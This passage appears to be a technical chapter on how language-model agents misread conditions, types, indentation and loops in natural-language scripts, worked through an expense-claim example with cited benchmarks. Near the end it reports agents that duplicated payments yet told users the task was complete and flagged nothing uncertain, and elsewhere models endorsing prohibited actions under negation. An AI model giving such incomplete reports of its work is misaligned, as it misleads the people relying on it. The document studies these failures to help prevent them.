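Some languages check the type of every answer from a model before the program can use it. Kizito (2026), in *Turn*, presents one in which the programmer describes the expected answer as a *struct*, a group of named fields with types. For the amount of a claim, the code could look roughly like this:

```
struct Reading { amount: Num }
let r = infer Reading { "Find the amount of this claim: ..." };
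```

Turn handles the request in four steps:

1. Before the run, the compiler turns the struct into a schema that requires a field called `amount` containing a number.
2. When the run reaches `infer`, Turn pauses the program and sends the model the prompt, the schema and the agent's context.
3. Turn checks the reply against the schema and stores it in `r` if it fits.
4. If the reply doesn't fit, Turn sends the model the error and asks again, by default up to three times. After that it raises an error, which the program can catch.

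Kizito proves that if `infer` finishes without an error, every field has its declared type. This is a stronger guarantee than Semantic Task Program's, where a failed conversion can remain as text. But the proof doesn't cover whether a number is correct, so `infer` can return 1.2 instead of 1,200 without an error.

For claim E, this schema could lead the model to invent an amount, as a digits-only constraint would. Turn requires every declared field, so it rejects "N/A" and requests a number. A 0 would pass the check. The programmer can avoid this by adding a true-or-false field called `found`, but then has to test it before using the amount.

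Turn also provides a confidence score between 0 and 1, which it takes from the model's token probabilities. A program could send any amount that scores below 0.7 to a person, but if the provider doesn't supply token probabilities, Turn sets every score to 0.5 and the program would send every amount. When a program adds two uncertain numbers, Turn multiplies their scores, so the sum of 100 amounts that each score 0.99 would score only 0.37. That is the chance that all 100 are correct if the scores are accurate and errors are independent. But errors may not be independent, because a model that misunderstands the commas in a file may misread every large amount in it, with high confidence. Kizito's tests confirm that Turn combines scores as designed, but they don't measure whether answers with higher scores are more likely to be correct.

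Constrained decoding doesn't make the values much more accurate either. Singh and colleagues tested it with three models on the meeting transcripts, and the share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. Verma adds that such constraints can't enforce agreement between fields, such as between a reported count and the number of items in a list. A program has to check that afterwards.

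An example from Wu and colleagues shows how little a valid type can mean. In Imprompt, a programmer can write:

```
let x = reason "What day of the week is it today?" as Bool
```

`Bool` allows only true and false, so it cannot represent a day of the week. The program still stores one of those two values in `x`, and a later `if x` will follow a branch without any error. Wu and colleagues call this conversion "semantically questionable" and note that it may also distort the model's answer.

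Imprompt's type checker does report an error before the program runs if a programmer uses a free-text answer as a condition without converting it to `Bool`. But it accepts a conversion from any type to any other, because a type in Imprompt only describes which strings are allowed. Wu and colleagues mention that a stricter version could require the two types to be compatible, as many programming languages do. That rule might reject converting a weekday to true or false, but it would accept 1.2 in place of 1,200, since both are numbers.

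## Conditions: how a branch is misread

An agent can convert every amount correctly and still follow the wrong branch for a claim, either because it interprets the condition differently than the author intended or because it gets the facts of the claim wrong. Suppose the agent approves claim D, the late claim for 80. It may have read line 4 as applying only to claims over 100, so that lateness doesn't matter for smaller ones. Or it may have read the line as the author intended but judged D to be on time. Both errors produce the same total, 275.

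A misunderstood condition needs new wording, while a misjudged fact needs better data, a clearer question or a check in code. To find out which error occurred, someone needs the agent's answer to each test. If the agent recorded "late: yes" for claim D and approved it anyway, it had the fact right. AgentProg makes the error easier to identify because its model writes each condition as a line of Python, where the parentheses show how the model grouped the tests.

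A model can also go wrong after it has judged a condition correctly. *Test, then Route* (2026) examined how models work internally when they follow rules of the form "if P then A, else B", such as flagging an order over a limit and approving any other. It found that judging the condition and choosing the answer are separable. The judging worked in much the same way across languages and kinds of condition, but the choosing depended on the exact words for the two actions. So a model could in principle judge an order to be over the limit and still answer "approve", though the experiment doesn't show how often this happens. A host program can remove that risk by taking a yes or no from the model and following the branch itself.

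The table applies six kinds of misreading to the expense script. It assumes that everything else goes right, including the report on claim E.

| Kind | Wording in the script | What the agent does | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range end | "over 100" | includes 100, so it refers B | 95 |
| "And" with "or" | line 4 as it stands | ignores lateness for claims up to 100 | 275 |
| Negation | "there is no receipt" | looks for claims with a receipt | 1,395 |
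| Vague word | "large" instead of "over 100" | decides that 1,200 isn't large | 1,395 |
| Missing `else` | lines 7 and 8 come after the `if` block, with no `else` | approves every claim, even after asking the manager | 1,475 |
| Outdated value | {amount}, stored for each claim | tests C with B's amount | 1,395 |

Three of the misreadings give a total of 1,395 because each approves claim C. A reader can therefore tell from the total which claim went wrong, but not why.

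### Range ends

The age script from Tian and colleagues sorts people into three groups. In shortened form, with the user's age in {age}, the conditions are:

```
if {age} < 18:
    call the user a minor
else, if {age} is between 18 and 65:
    call the user an adult
else:
    call the user a senior citizen
```

The word "between" has four possible readings, depending on whether 18 and 65 belong to the range.

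| Ages that count as "between 18 and 65" | Age 17 | Age 18 | Age 65 | Age 66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 65 | minor | adult | adult | senior |
| 18 to 64 | minor | adult | senior | senior |
| 19 to 65 | minor | senior | adult | senior |
| 19 to 64 | minor | senior | senior | senior |

A user aged exactly 18 fails the first test, because 18 isn't less than 18. If the range for adults excludes both ends, the user fails that test too and ends up in the last branch, so the script classifies an 18-year-old as a senior citizen.

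Programming languages have no shared convention for whether a range includes its endpoints, so there isn't one for the model to follow. `BETWEEN 18 AND 65` in the database language SQL includes both 18 and 65, while `range(18, 65)` in Python includes 18 but not 65.

A current model would probably label the 18-year-old correctly, because the branch for minors stops just below 18 and calling someone of that age a senior citizen is absurd. The script has no similar clues for 65, which is a plausible age for either label. An answer of "65 and a half" is another problem, because 65.5 is outside the range even if the range includes both ends.

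The simplest repair is `else, if {age} <= 65`. The first branch has already dealt with everyone under 18, so the line needs only the upper limit. But a reader can then no longer understand the line without the one above it. Writing "from 18 to 65, including both" is longer but makes sense by itself.

"Over 100" is clearer than "between", and claim B in the expense script is there to check it. Phrases such as "up to 100", "until Friday" and "within 30 days" are more ambiguous. For "within 30 days", the writer also has to decide which day counts as the first.

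### "And" together with "or"

Line 4 of the expense script joins three tests: "if the amount is over 100 and there is no receipt or the claim is late". The author means (over 100 and no receipt) or late. A narrower reading is over 100 and (no receipt or late), which treats the missing receipt and the lateness as two possible faults of a large claim. Three yes/no tests have eight combinations of answers:

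| Over 100 | No receipt | Late | Author's reading | Narrower reading | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | approve | approve | A |
| no | no | yes | **ask** | **approve** | D |
| no | yes | no | approve | approve | B |
| no | yes | yes | **ask** | **approve** | |
| yes | no | no | approve | approve | |
| yes | no | yes | ask | ask | |
| yes | yes | no | ask | ask | C |
| yes | yes | yes | ask | ask | |

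The readings disagree in two of the eight rows, both for late claims of 100 or less. One such claim is D, which is for 80, has a receipt, and is late. Under the author's reading, being late is enough to send it to the manager. Under the narrower reading, a claim can go to the manager only if its amount is over 100, so the agent approves claim D. The total is then 95 + 100 + 80 = 275 instead of 195.

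Under the narrower reading, the agent's only mistakes are approving claims that the author would have referred. The employees get their money and the manager gets fewer messages, so nobody has a reason to complain. In a month without small late claims, the two readings give identical results.

Python and most other programming languages apply "and" before "or", which gives the author's reading, but English has no such rule. A comma helps, as in "over 100 and there is no receipt, or the claim is late", but someone editing the line can easily drop it.

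### How people use "and", "or" and "not"

The author may also write a condition that doesn't express what they mean. Pane and Myers (2000), in *Tabular and Textual Methods for Selecting Objects from a Group*, studied how people without training express and interpret conditions. By their account in a later chapter, children and adults worked with a grid of nine coloured shapes. In some problems, participants wrote a query to select shapes that were already marked. In others, they were given a query and marked the shapes that matched it. They solved every problem twice, once with text and once with a form.

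The participants took "and" to mean either that both tests must hold or that one was enough, depending on the context. They applied "not" to more or less of the query depending on whether the next operator was "and" or "or". They often ignored parentheses.

Everyday English also uses "and" to combine groups. An employer who writes "refer the late claims and the claims over 100" wants the manager to see both groups. A program that refers only claims that are both late and over 100 follows logic but not the employer's wishes. So for scripts written by non-programmers, a model that applies the operators strictly isn't always more accurate.

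*An experimental study of the interpretation of logical operators in database querying* tested people untrained in logic on queries that used "and", "or" and "not" singly or together. They had more difficulty, measured by errors and response times, when a query mixed different operators.

The form that Pane and Myers tested avoids the words "and" and "or". Tests in the same column must all hold, and a shape qualifies if it matches any column. For the expense claims, it would look like this:

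| Ask the manager if all of this holds | or if all of this holds |
|---|---|
| amount over 100 | claim is late |
| no receipt | |

Participants wrote significantly better queries with the form than with text, but they interpreted queries about equally well with either. The study therefore supports using a form to help an author work out a condition. It gives no reason to expect that other people will read the result more accurately, and it didn't involve language models.

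### Negation and "unless"

A negation can be unclear in what it covers. "If the claim doesn't have a receipt or a signature" could describe a claim that lacks both or one that lacks either. "Unless" adds a negation that is easy to overlook. The author could replace lines 4 to 7 with one sentence:

```
approve {claim} unless it is late, or over 100 without a receipt
```

An agent that overlooks "unless" approves exactly the wrong claims, C and D, for a total of 1,280.

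The sentence also doesn't specify what happens to the exceptions. Wu and colleagues illustrate Imprompt with an example that has this gap, a program that assesses whether a use of copyrighted material is fair. Their English description labels a work that isn't transformative "Unlikely Fair Use" unless its purpose is clearly parody or critique, but it gives no verdict for a parody. The Imprompt version reproduces the omission. It has an `if` for works that are not parodies and no `else`, so it outputs nothing for a parody that isn't transformative.

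Recent models still make mistakes with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71 percent of cases after the question was negated. Asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", a model might still answer "Madrid". The paper traced correct answers to parts of the model that suppress "Madrid" while promoting another city, such as Paris. These questions test what a model recalls, while the agent in the expense script can read the word "no" in the receipt column, which should be easier. The percentages are therefore a reason to test negated conditions, but they don't estimate how often line 4 will fail.

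Negation may be riskier in instructions about what an agent is allowed to do. Elkins and Chun (2026), as summarized in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), found that open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77 percent of the time under a simple negation and 100 percent under a compound one. The same summary describes 2023 tests of now outdated models, in which larger models were sometimes less sensitive to negation than smaller ones.

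Models also violate some prohibitions even when they show signs of having understood them, and *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied why. A writer can often avoid the problem by naming the action that the agent should take. For example, "don't approve late claims" leaves the agent to find an alternative, so the writer could replace it with "send late claims to the manager."

### Vague words

A word like "large" has no fixed number of possible readings, unlike a range end, which has only a few. If line 4 used "large" instead of "over 100", an agent that considered 100 large would refer claim B. In a file full of flights for 3,000, it might consider 1,200 ordinary and approve claim C. The model interprets the line again for each claim, so it may also apply different cutoffs within one run.

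"Recent" also depends on today's date. A model that doesn't receive the date may guess it, or may judge whether a claim is recent by comparing the claim's date with the others in the file.

A yes-or-no answer to a vague condition hides the vagueness. The program for copyrighted material records only true or false for whether a work is "highly transformative" and whether its commercial impact is "negligible". The stored values don't show whether the case was obvious or very close.

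Sometimes a vague word is still the right choice. Nobody can list in advance everything that makes a claim "look like a duplicate", and a made-up threshold would be worse than the model's judgement. But an expense policy normally has a figure, and the script should use it.

### Missing branches

People often leave out what should happen when a condition is false. In two earlier studies, Pane and Myers asked people who had never programmed to describe, among other things, how the video game PacMan works. The participants expected objects to continue what they were doing and mentioned only changes, as in "if pacman hits a wall, he stops". A person fills in the rest without difficulty. An author might write in the same way:

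```
if the claim is late:
    ask the manager about {claim}
approve {claim}
```

In ordinary code, the last line runs for every claim, so the program asks the manager about a late claim and immediately approves it. A language model may infer that the author meant "otherwise approve", or it may follow the lines literally. Both readings are defensible.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how well models fill such gaps. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions). They built prompts that each stated only some of the requirements, and checked the output of three models from 2024 and early 2025. They counted a requirement as guessed if a model met it more than 98 percent of the time without being told.

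| Type of unstated requirement | Guessed (%) |
|---|---|
| Format, such as putting a summary first | 70.7 |
| All types | 41.1 |
| Conditional, such as a warning that applies only in some cases | 22.9 |

Conditional requirements were much harder to guess, probably because they concern unusual cases. Claim E is such a case, and the expense script contains no instruction for it. Newer models may guess more, but a model can stop guessing correctly when its provider updates it. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48 percent less likely than the May version to produce skimmable output when the prompt didn't ask for it. Across the updates that Yang and colleagues tested, drops of more than 20 percent were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

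An `else` can also cover too much, because it handles every case that fails the earlier tests, including cases the author never considered. The age script classifies a user who types 200 as a senior citizen. It does the same for a user who types "rather not say" if the agent treats both comparisons as false. For claim E, the agent can't tell whether the amount is over 100, but line 4 allows only two outcomes. An agent that treats "not known to be over 100" as "not over 100" goes to the `else` branch and approves the claim.

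### Outdated values

A condition can be clear and the agent's logic correct, yet the value may have changed since the agent stored it:

```
record whether the manager has replied as {replied}
wait one day
if {replied} is no:
    remind the manager
```

If the manager replies during the day, {replied} still contains "no". An agent that uses the stored value sends an unnecessary reminder, while one that treats the condition as a question about the inbox checks again and sends nothing. Semantic Task Program substitutes a variable's current value, but that is the value the agent last stored, which may be out of date. The `while` loop that tests {systemStatus} has the same problem, and so does the Agent Script example in which the `if` runs before the model has recorded its decision.

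Authors may also expect an `if` to apply whenever its condition becomes true. Participants in the PacMan study often described rules this way, such as "when pacman loses all his lives, its game over". An `if` in a script applies only when the run reaches it. An author who writes "if the manager agrees, approve the claim" may expect the agent to wait for the answer or keep checking for it. An agent that tests the condition once, a second after messaging the manager, will find no agreement and move on.

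Moving the check to the line directly above the `if` fixes the reminder. For the manager's approval, the script needs an instruction to wait, a time limit, and something to do when the limit passes.

### Many branches and nested conditions

Even clear conditions become harder to follow as their number grows. *Video-IFBench* (2026) tested whether models that answer questions about videos could pick the right one of several conditional instructions. Adding branches whose conditions were false made the models less reliable. Moving the correct branch further down also lowered performance, because most models preferred the first branch. Deeper nesting made it harder for the models to find the correct path.

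An expense script involves no video, so the effect may be smaller there. But the order of branches is easy to change, and a bias toward the first branch does less harm if that branch is the cautious one. In the expense script, the cautious branch (line 5, "ask the manager") already comes first.

*IFHierBench* (2026) found a similar effect of nesting in text. It tested seven leading models on 600 prompts with automatically checkable requirements at four depths. The models handled flat lists well, but accuracy fell sharply with depth, and the strongest model only just exceeded 50 percent. The researchers generated the prompts from templates, so the wording was more uniform than in prompts that people write. The result is still evidence against splitting a complicated condition by putting one `if` inside another.

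### When the order of two tests matters

The stepwise version of Imprompt keeps earlier questions in the prompt, and there "the claim is late and the excuse is weak" can give a different result from "the excuse is weak and the claim is late". Wu and colleagues attribute this to what they call *prompting effects*.

In their rules, the host program keeps a prompt history, written π. To ask question *s*, it appends *s* to the history, and the model's answer comes from the probabilities that the longer text, π·*s*, produces. No rule removes anything from the history, so when the program asks two questions, the prompt for the first doesn't include the second, but the prompt for the second includes both.

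Some invented numbers show how this can affect a branch. Suppose the model answers yes with these probabilities:

| Question | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Was the claim late? | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Is the excuse weak? | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Asking about lateness first makes the model stricter about the excuse. The chance that both answers are yes is 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54 in that order, compared with 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 if the program asks about the excuse first. The same claim is therefore more likely to reach the manager when the lateness question comes first, although the author's condition hasn't changed.

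Even when both orders give the same answer, they leave different histories, which can influence the answers to later questions. Wu and colleagues tested different ways of compiling a program, not different orders of questions, so it is unclear how often the order matters in practice. It should matter less for plain facts, such as whether the receipt column contains "no", than for close judgements.

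A host program can avoid the effect by asking each question in a new conversation that contains only the claim and the question. This takes more tokens because the program resends the claim each time. Imprompt's core language can't do this, though Wu and colleagues suggest adding commands that would reset the history or remove part of it. When one judgement should depend on another, the script's author can include the earlier answer by name. The program for copyrighted material asks for an assessment of the commercial impact, stores it as `imp`, and then asks whether {imp} is negligible.

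### Repairs and what they cost

Most repairs make a condition longer, and some make it harder to read.

| Repair | What it prevents | Cost in readability |
|---|---|---|
| One test per line | wrong grouping of "and" and "or" | more lines, and an action may appear twice |
| Explicit range ends | disputes over values such as 65 | a few extra words |
| Named yes/no values | misjudged facts that nobody can trace | the reader has to look up each name |
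| Explicit `else` | guesses about the remaining cases | lines for cases that seem obvious |
| A question to the user | a guess at what the author meant | none in the script if the author answers beforehand, an extra branch if the agent asks during the run |

Applied to the body of the loop in the expense script, the first four could give this:

```
record whether {claim} is late as {late}: yes, no or unclear
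record whether its amount is greater than 100 as {over100}: yes, no or unclear
record whether it has a receipt as {hasReceipt}: yes or no

if {late} is yes:
    ask the manager about {claim}
else, if {late} is unclear or {over100} is unclear:
    tell user "Please check {claim}"
else, if {over100} is yes and {hasReceipt} is no:
    ask the manager about {claim}
else:
    approve {claim}
    add the amount of {claim} to {total}
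```

A and B are approved, C and D go to the manager, the user is told about E, and the total is 195. No line mixes "and" with "or", and no condition is nested inside another. The name {hasReceipt} is positive because a variable called {noReceipt} would lead to tests like "{noReceipt} is no".

The new version is longer, at twelve lines instead of five. A manager could read the original condition aloud in one breath, but has to trace the new one from top to bottom. "Ask the manager" also appears twice, so someone who changes one of those lines may forget the other. For a condition with a single test, such as "if the claim is late", this much structure would only make the script harder to read.

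Adding a rule for every imaginable case also reduces accuracy. When Yang and colleagues increased the number of requirements in a prompt from one to 19, the models followed the stated requirements less reliably, with a drop of up to 19 percent. The drop was largest for smaller models. It therefore makes sense to clarify only the points where two readings would lead to different actions. Exact comparisons can move into ordinary code, where extra rules don't add to the prompt.

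A question is the best repair when the author doesn't know the answer either. Whoever wrote the age script may never have considered people aged exactly 65, in which case rewording the condition can't settle which group they belong in. The question should present a concrete case, such as "Is a person aged 65 an adult or a senior citizen?", because people can answer that without knowing that "between" is ambiguous. If the question comes up while the author is writing the script, the author can put the answer straight into the condition. During a run, the agent has to wait for a reply, and it may have to ask again on a later run unless someone adds the answer to the script.

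## Loops, indentation and long runs: where steps are skipped or repeated

Even if an agent judges every expense claim correctly, it can report a wrong total by running a line for the wrong claims or the wrong number of times. In the expense script, the indentation shows which lines belong to the loop and its branches. The agent also has to keep track of which claims it has handled, which gets harder as the table gets longer.

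### Indentation in Python and in a prompt

Before Python runs a program, its *parser* works out which lines belong together by counting the spaces at the start of each line and keeping a list of the depths of all open blocks. If the expense script were Python, the list at line 7 would be 0, 4 and 8. Line 8 also starts with eight spaces, so it joins the same block. Line 9 starts with none, so the parser closes both the `else` block and the loop.

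The spaces before line 8, which adds the amount to {total}, therefore determine when it runs:

| Spaces before line 8 | When the line runs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | for each approved claim | 195 |
| 6 | never, because no open block has this depth and Python reports an error | none |
| 4 | for every claim | 1,475 |
| 0 | once after the loop, for claim E, which has no amount | 0 |

The total of 1,475 is the sum of the four readable amounts, 95 + 100 + 1,200 + 80. The agent correctly asks the manager about C and D but still adds them to the total. A missing `else` would give the same total, but the agent would also approve C and D. Here it approves only A and B, so checking the approvals would not reveal the error.

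A language model has no such parser. It receives both the spaces and the words as tokens and infers the blocks from them. It has learned what indentation means from a great deal of Python code, so it will normally group the lines as Python would. But if an editing mistake leaves line 8 indented by four spaces, the layout and the wording conflict. The model may follow the layout in one run and report 1,475, but in another infer from the words "Approved total" that the line applies only to approved claims.

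Here, guessing from the wording repairs the script, but it is less reliable when a line makes sense in either place. For example, if an author adds "write {claim} to the log" after line 8, the log could be meant for only the approved claims or for all of them.

Stating the indentation rule in the prompt may help, but models don't always follow rules that conflict with what they learned in training. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave 11 models the formal rules of a small programming language but swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, such as plus and minus. On short programs, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from at least 99 percent to 79 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by only one to three points. Marinov, Thimmaiah and Srinivasa (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*,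 also found that models relied on prior training and did especially badly under altered rules. A script that follows Python's convention is therefore safer than one with its own rule, such as "a blank line ends the block".

Neither result measures how well models read indentation. Thimmaiah and colleagues chose a language that marks its blocks with braces because in Python a model would first have to work out the blocks from the indentation.

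### How a script loses its layout

Scripts often pass through emails, chat windows and documents, which can change their layout:

| What happens | Effect on the expense script |
|---|---|
| Copying removes the spaces at the start of each line | nothing marks the end of the `else` block |
| Line 8 starts with a tab, line 7 with eight spaces | the lines align in some editors and not in others |
| Line 4 wraps after "receipt" | "or the claim is late:" becomes a separate line |
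| Someone pastes the script into Markdown as ordinary text | neighbouring lines merge into a paragraph |

Python would reject a program with any of these faults, but a language model can run all four versions without warning the author that it had to guess the structure.

Line numbers help if the order of the lines is lost as well. In *StepBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 had to put shuffled steps back in order. It restored the exact order for 86.8 percent of two-step procedures but only 33.1 percent of those with nine or more steps. Some of its other orders may also have worked, since some steps can be done in any order.

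A writer can protect a script's layout in Markdown by putting a *code fence*, usually three backticks, on a line above and below it. Because the opening and closing marks are the same, a fenced example inside the script can end the outer block too soon. *LatentMD* (2026) tested how well models handle such marks in text they write. In JSON, a data format with different opening and closing braces, every model produced valid output at every depth of nesting. In Python texts that open and close with the same three quotation marks, the larger models' output was valid in only 32 to 68 percent of cases, depending on the test. Reading a script is a different task, but the result is a reason to prefer distinct opening and closing marks, such as "for each claim" and "end for each claim".

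Models have even more trouble writing text that consists only of layout. Whitespace is a programming language made up of spaces, tabs and line breaks. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) found that no model wrote a valid program in it. The models' attempts included code fences and English introductions, which the Whitespace interpreter rejected.

For code with braces, indentation seems to matter little. In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed unnecessary indentation, spaces and line breaks from programs, then had ten models fill in a missing part. On average, the models did about as well as before. But the researchers kept the indentation in Python, where it carries meaning, so the test doesn't show what happens when a script loses the only thing that marks its blocks. One model, Gemini 1.5, did worse when the researchers removed just one kind of formatting, which resembles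 the damage from careless copying.

Small changes to a text can also affect answers to ordinary questions. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) altered multiple-choice questions without changing their meaning. The most harmful change to the words or their spacing lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. These changes included typos, so spacing alone may lower accuracy less. Tran's *perturber* (2026) gives examples in which doubling a space turned a correct answer into a wrong one, but the examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

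Models that reason before answering are less affected by changes to code. In *TREAT* (2025), such changes lowered performance by less than 3 percent on average for models such as GPT-5, but by more than 20 percent for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Misleading comments did the most harm, so an outdated comment such as "# add every claim" above line 8 may be a bigger risk than a stray space.

Consistent formatting can also make a model's answers more similar to one another. *PromptResponse* (2026) found this for coding prompts in JSON and YAML, two structured data formats, though similar answers aren't necessarily correct.

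### How loops go wrong

With perfect indentation, an agent can still lose its place in a loop. The table shows some ways this can happen, assuming that the agent handles every other claim correctly:

| Failure | What the agent does | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | finishes after A | 95 |
| Repeating an item | handles B twice | 295 |
| Losing the count | counts C twice, then stops after D as the fifth claim | 195 |
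| Carrying over a value | still has "late: yes" from D when it reaches E | 195 |
| Changing the list | deletes each approved claim from {claims} during the loop | 95 |
| Ending a `while` loop too soon | sees no more claims on the screen, though D and E are further down | 195 |

Three of these runs end with the correct total. When the agent loses count, it tells no one about E. When it carries over a value, it sends E to the manager as a late claim instead of reporting the missing amount. In the last run, it neither asks the manager about D nor reports E.

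Changing a list during a loop causes the same problem in ordinary code. Python tracks its position in a list by number. If the loop handles A in position 1 and then deletes it, B moves up to position 1. Python then goes to position 2, which now contains C, and skips B. To avoid this, an author can leave {claims} unchanged and store the approved claims in a second list.

An agent can easily stop too soon when the screen shows only part of a list. *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026) describes an agent that had to find the three most expensive of 20 items in a shopping cart. It scrolled through overlapping views and answered after seeing about 13 different items. The system then revised the plan to have the agent record the items it had seen and continue until it reached both the end of the list and the expected count. On the next attempt, the agent still gave the same early answer.

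Some agent software also ends a run on a signal that the model may give by accident. According to *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), the framework Agno ends its loop when the model's reply contains no tool call. A model that only writes "Two claims done, three to go" could end the run. In another framework, Dify, a loop can end when a condition holds, or when it reaches a maximum count or a step that exits the loop.

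A loop may also never end. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 faults, across 47 projects, that could cause endless loops. A common cause was a retry without a limit. If the message to the manager keeps failing, an agent without a limit keeps resending it and running up costs.

### When an action happens twice

A retry can repeat an action that has already worked. Suppose the agent pays claim A, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent pays again, the employee receives 190 while {total} increases by only 95.

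*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested agents with faults of this kind. Agents duplicated an action in 20 percent of the runs with a fault when using GPT-6 Sol, 23 percent with Claude Opus 5.5 and 26 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the runs with duplicates. In 80 percent, they also listed no action as uncertain, so a reader of the final report would have had no reason to check.

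Models differ widely in how often they repeat or skip steps. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) counted runs in which an agent repeated a successful action or failed to redo an unsuccessful one. This happened in 11.8 percent of the runs with faults for Claude Fable 5.1, 27.3 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 77.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. In about a third of these cases, the repeated action took effect twice, for instance as a second payment. Most of the others were harmless because the app rejected the repeat or the value was already set, but the agent hadn't checked beforehand.

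### The arithmetic of long runs

Suppose the agent tests each claim, acts on it and updates the total. At three steps per claim, a table with 20 claims takes 60 steps. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance of an error-free run is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 percent.

In general, the chance of completing *t* steps without an error is *p*ᵗ, where *p* is the accuracy per step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the length *H* at which the success rate falls to *s*: *H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*). With *s* at one half, the formula gives the last column of this table:

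| Accuracy per step | 60-step runs without an error | Length at which half of runs contain an error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 55% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 94% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.4% | 6,932 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent makes runs ten times as long possible, even though the gain looks small on a test of single steps.

Real errors are rarely independent, because one error can cause others. Sinha and colleagues demonstrated this with a task much like keeping {total}. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word at a time. The model had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones and checked whether it added the next number correctly to the total it had. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn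 100. They call this effect *self-conditioning*. Many wrong answers in the text make another wrong answer a more likely continuation.

At the same average accuracy, fewer runs contain errors when the errors are clustered. In 100 runs of 60 steps each, an accuracy of 99 percent per step gives about 60 errors. If the errors are independent, they affect about 45 runs. If each affected run contains six errors, only ten runs are affected, but each needs more corrections.

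Length itself can also reduce accuracy. In the same experiment, smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct. If per-step accuracy starts at 99 percent and then declines, fewer than 55 percent of 60-step runs will be error-free.

Checks can reduce the number of errors left at the end of a long run. If a check repaired nine out of ten errors right after each step and introduced none, accuracy per step would rise from 99 to 99.9 percent, and about 94 percent of 60-step runs would end without an uncorrected error. But a model may check its own work poorly. When Sinha and colleagues had models recheck the total at every turn, some smaller Gemma models improved at first but used up the available context sooner. Qwen3 models that reason before answering hardly improved, and some made new arithmetic mistakes during the check.

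### Experiments on following a given procedure

To keep GPT-4 from skipping steps in algorithms written in English, Zheng and colleagues numbered the steps, had the model write out values before comparing them, and banned words such as "Repeat" that might replace the actual work. With these instructions, GPT-4 solved all 260 cases of 26 algorithms. It solved 65.4 percent when the prompt gave the algorithms as Python code instead. The English was more detailed than the code, so this is better evidence for spelling out the steps than for using English. Most inputs had ten items or fewer, so the test didn't show whether GPT-4 could handle long loops.

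Reasoning helped models handle longer versions of the running-total task. When they had to answer directly, nearly all of the Qwen3 and Gemma models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best of them had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. Reasoning models could process much longer lists in a single reply. With at least 80 percent accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 added 432 and GPT-5 added 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. Reasoning also removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

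Other procedures remained difficult for open models in 2026. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 such models two numbers and a list of steps such as "S₅ = S₄ / S₂". Average accuracy fell from 63 percent with 5 steps to 20 percent with 95. With longer procedures, models more often wrote out fewer steps than the prompt contained or gave no usable answer. Accuracy also fell when a step needed a value from several steps earlier. Models that gave a wrong answer almost never corrected it later in the same reply.

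These averages don't fit a single error rate per step, because 63 percent accuracy over 5 steps would then imply about 0.02 percent over 95, and the actual figure was 20 percent. The averages combine strong and weak models, and easy additions and hard divisions. The strong models and easy tasks probably account for most of the successful long runs. The procedures had no branches or tools, and the study didn't include the leading commercial models.

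Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, asked newer models, including a commercial one, to work out the results of 400 cases from real Python and C++ programs without running the code. In one case, a loop went through a text of 1,002 characters and updated several values for each character. The model had to give the final output and the values of three variables, both about halfway through the loop and at the end.

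| Question | GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol with minimal reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final output, shorter run | 93.0 | 46.2 |
| Final output, longer run | 77.0 | 32.9 |
| Values inside the loop | 65.5 | 7.8 |
| Values after the loop | 63.5 | 12.6 |

Reasoning again helped a lot, but even with it, the model gave the wrong values inside the loop in about a third of cases. The longer runs also involved different values and branches, so length may not be the only reason for the drop. Most of the programs were difficult contest solutions. The expense script is much simpler, so these percentages don't estimate its error rate.

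A model can reach the correct result without being able to describe every step. In the tests by Thimmaiah and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right final values for at least 99 percent of the short programs under the normal rules. When it had to list every rule and intermediate state, at most 32 percent of its lists were completely correct, though one wrong entry was enough to make a whole list wrong. Still, a log the model writes from memory is weaker evidence of what happened than one a host program records during the run.

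Reasoning models have become much better at long calculations and less affected by their own earlier mistakes, but they still have difficulty keeping exact values through a complicated loop without running code. An agent that remembers its steps better can still make a duplicate payment, because it may not know whether the last one went through.

### Counters, lists of finished items and fresh contexts

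Three common remedies address different failures:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Counter in the host program | skipped claims and early stops | an action can fail or happen twice within one pass |
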